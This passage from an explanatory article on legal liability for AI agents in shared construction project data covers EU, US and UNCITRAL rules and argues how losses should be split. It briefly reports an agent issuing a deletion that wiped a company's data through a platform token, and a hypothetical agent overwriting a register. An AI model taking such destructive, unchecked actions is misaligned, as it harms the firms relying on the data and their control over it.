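The EU has deferred these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. Most projects will therefore have to rely on contracts for logs and oversight. Even where the Act applies, its six-month minimum for keeping logs is shorter than many construction projects.

In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11 applies to electronic records that companies keep under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. It requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails of entries and actions that create, modify or delete these records. Changes must not obscure what a record contained before, and the company must keep the trail at least as long as the record. The rule could cover an agent that edits quality records at a medicine factory, but having one such record in a project space doesn't bring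 the rest of the space under the rule. It wouldn't normally apply to a project to build an ordinary hospital extension.

The **UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting** attributes an automated system's action, between the parties to a contract, to whomever their agreed procedure names. If they have agreed no procedure, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. In the dispute over the delivery date, that would be the contractor. Attribution alone would not make the agent's entry a valid change to the contract or decide who pays. The United Nations' trade law commission adopted the model law in 2024 as a template, and it has no force in a country until that country enacts it.

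Official guidance on agents is newer and more general. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, recommends that organisations limit in advance what an agent can do and keep people accountable for it. In February, the US standards institute NIST started an initiative on standards for AI agents. A RICS professional standard on the responsible use of AI took effect in March, and it requires surveyors' firms to tell clients in writing when they will use AI. None of these would settle which delivery date governs for the hospital's four firms.

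### Who should answer for the damage

The argument for making the operator liable is that it controls the agent. The contractor operating the agent chose it, gave it instructions, benefits from its work and holds its traces, while the supplier can't inspect it or insist on a safer one. Making one firm responsible also means the supplier doesn't have to work out whether the site manager, the language model or the platform was at fault. And an operator that pays for damage has a reason to test its agent and restrict its permissions.

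But some safeguards are beyond the operator's control. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions didn't cover the request that wiped PocketOS's data, although a customer who knew only the dashboard could reasonably have expected it to. Railway was also able to close the gap for all its customers at once, and later did. If platforms never bear any of the losses from such gaps, they have less reason to look for them.

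Platforms can fairly point out that PocketOS had left a valid token within its agent's reach, and that a platform can't tell a mistaken deletion from an intended one. A platform that had to pay for every bad edit would probably raise its prices or block agents altogether. Making a platform bear a share of the loss is easier to justify when it removed a safeguard that would have prevented the damage, or left that safeguard out of the route that agents use, without clearly telling customers.

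The client may also be responsible for a missing safeguard. Under the Department for Education's protocol, the client normally has to set up and configure the shared environment. If the client's administrator switches off version checks to speed up an import, and the agent then overwrites a register, the contractor shouldn't bear the whole cost.

Existing clauses can defeat all of this. The department's protocol states that neither party is liable to the other for an "unintended amendment" to information after it has been shared, unless the firm that shared it broke the rules. If the client shares its equipment list and the contractor's agent damages it, the clause, read literally, protects the contractor, because the client has broken no rule. A court might read it differently, but the parties can avoid the argument by stating that the clause doesn't cover changes made by agents.

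For the hospital project, the operator should pay the other firms first and then recover what it can from whoever removed the safeguard. The supplier then doesn't have to wait for the contractor and a software company to settle their dispute. But the contractor may recover little. If the damage comes to £20,000 and its contract with the platform caps claims at a year's fees of £6,000, it pays at least £14,000 itself. Before the agent gets write access, the contractor should check that cap and ask its insurer whether the policy covers an agent's mistakes.
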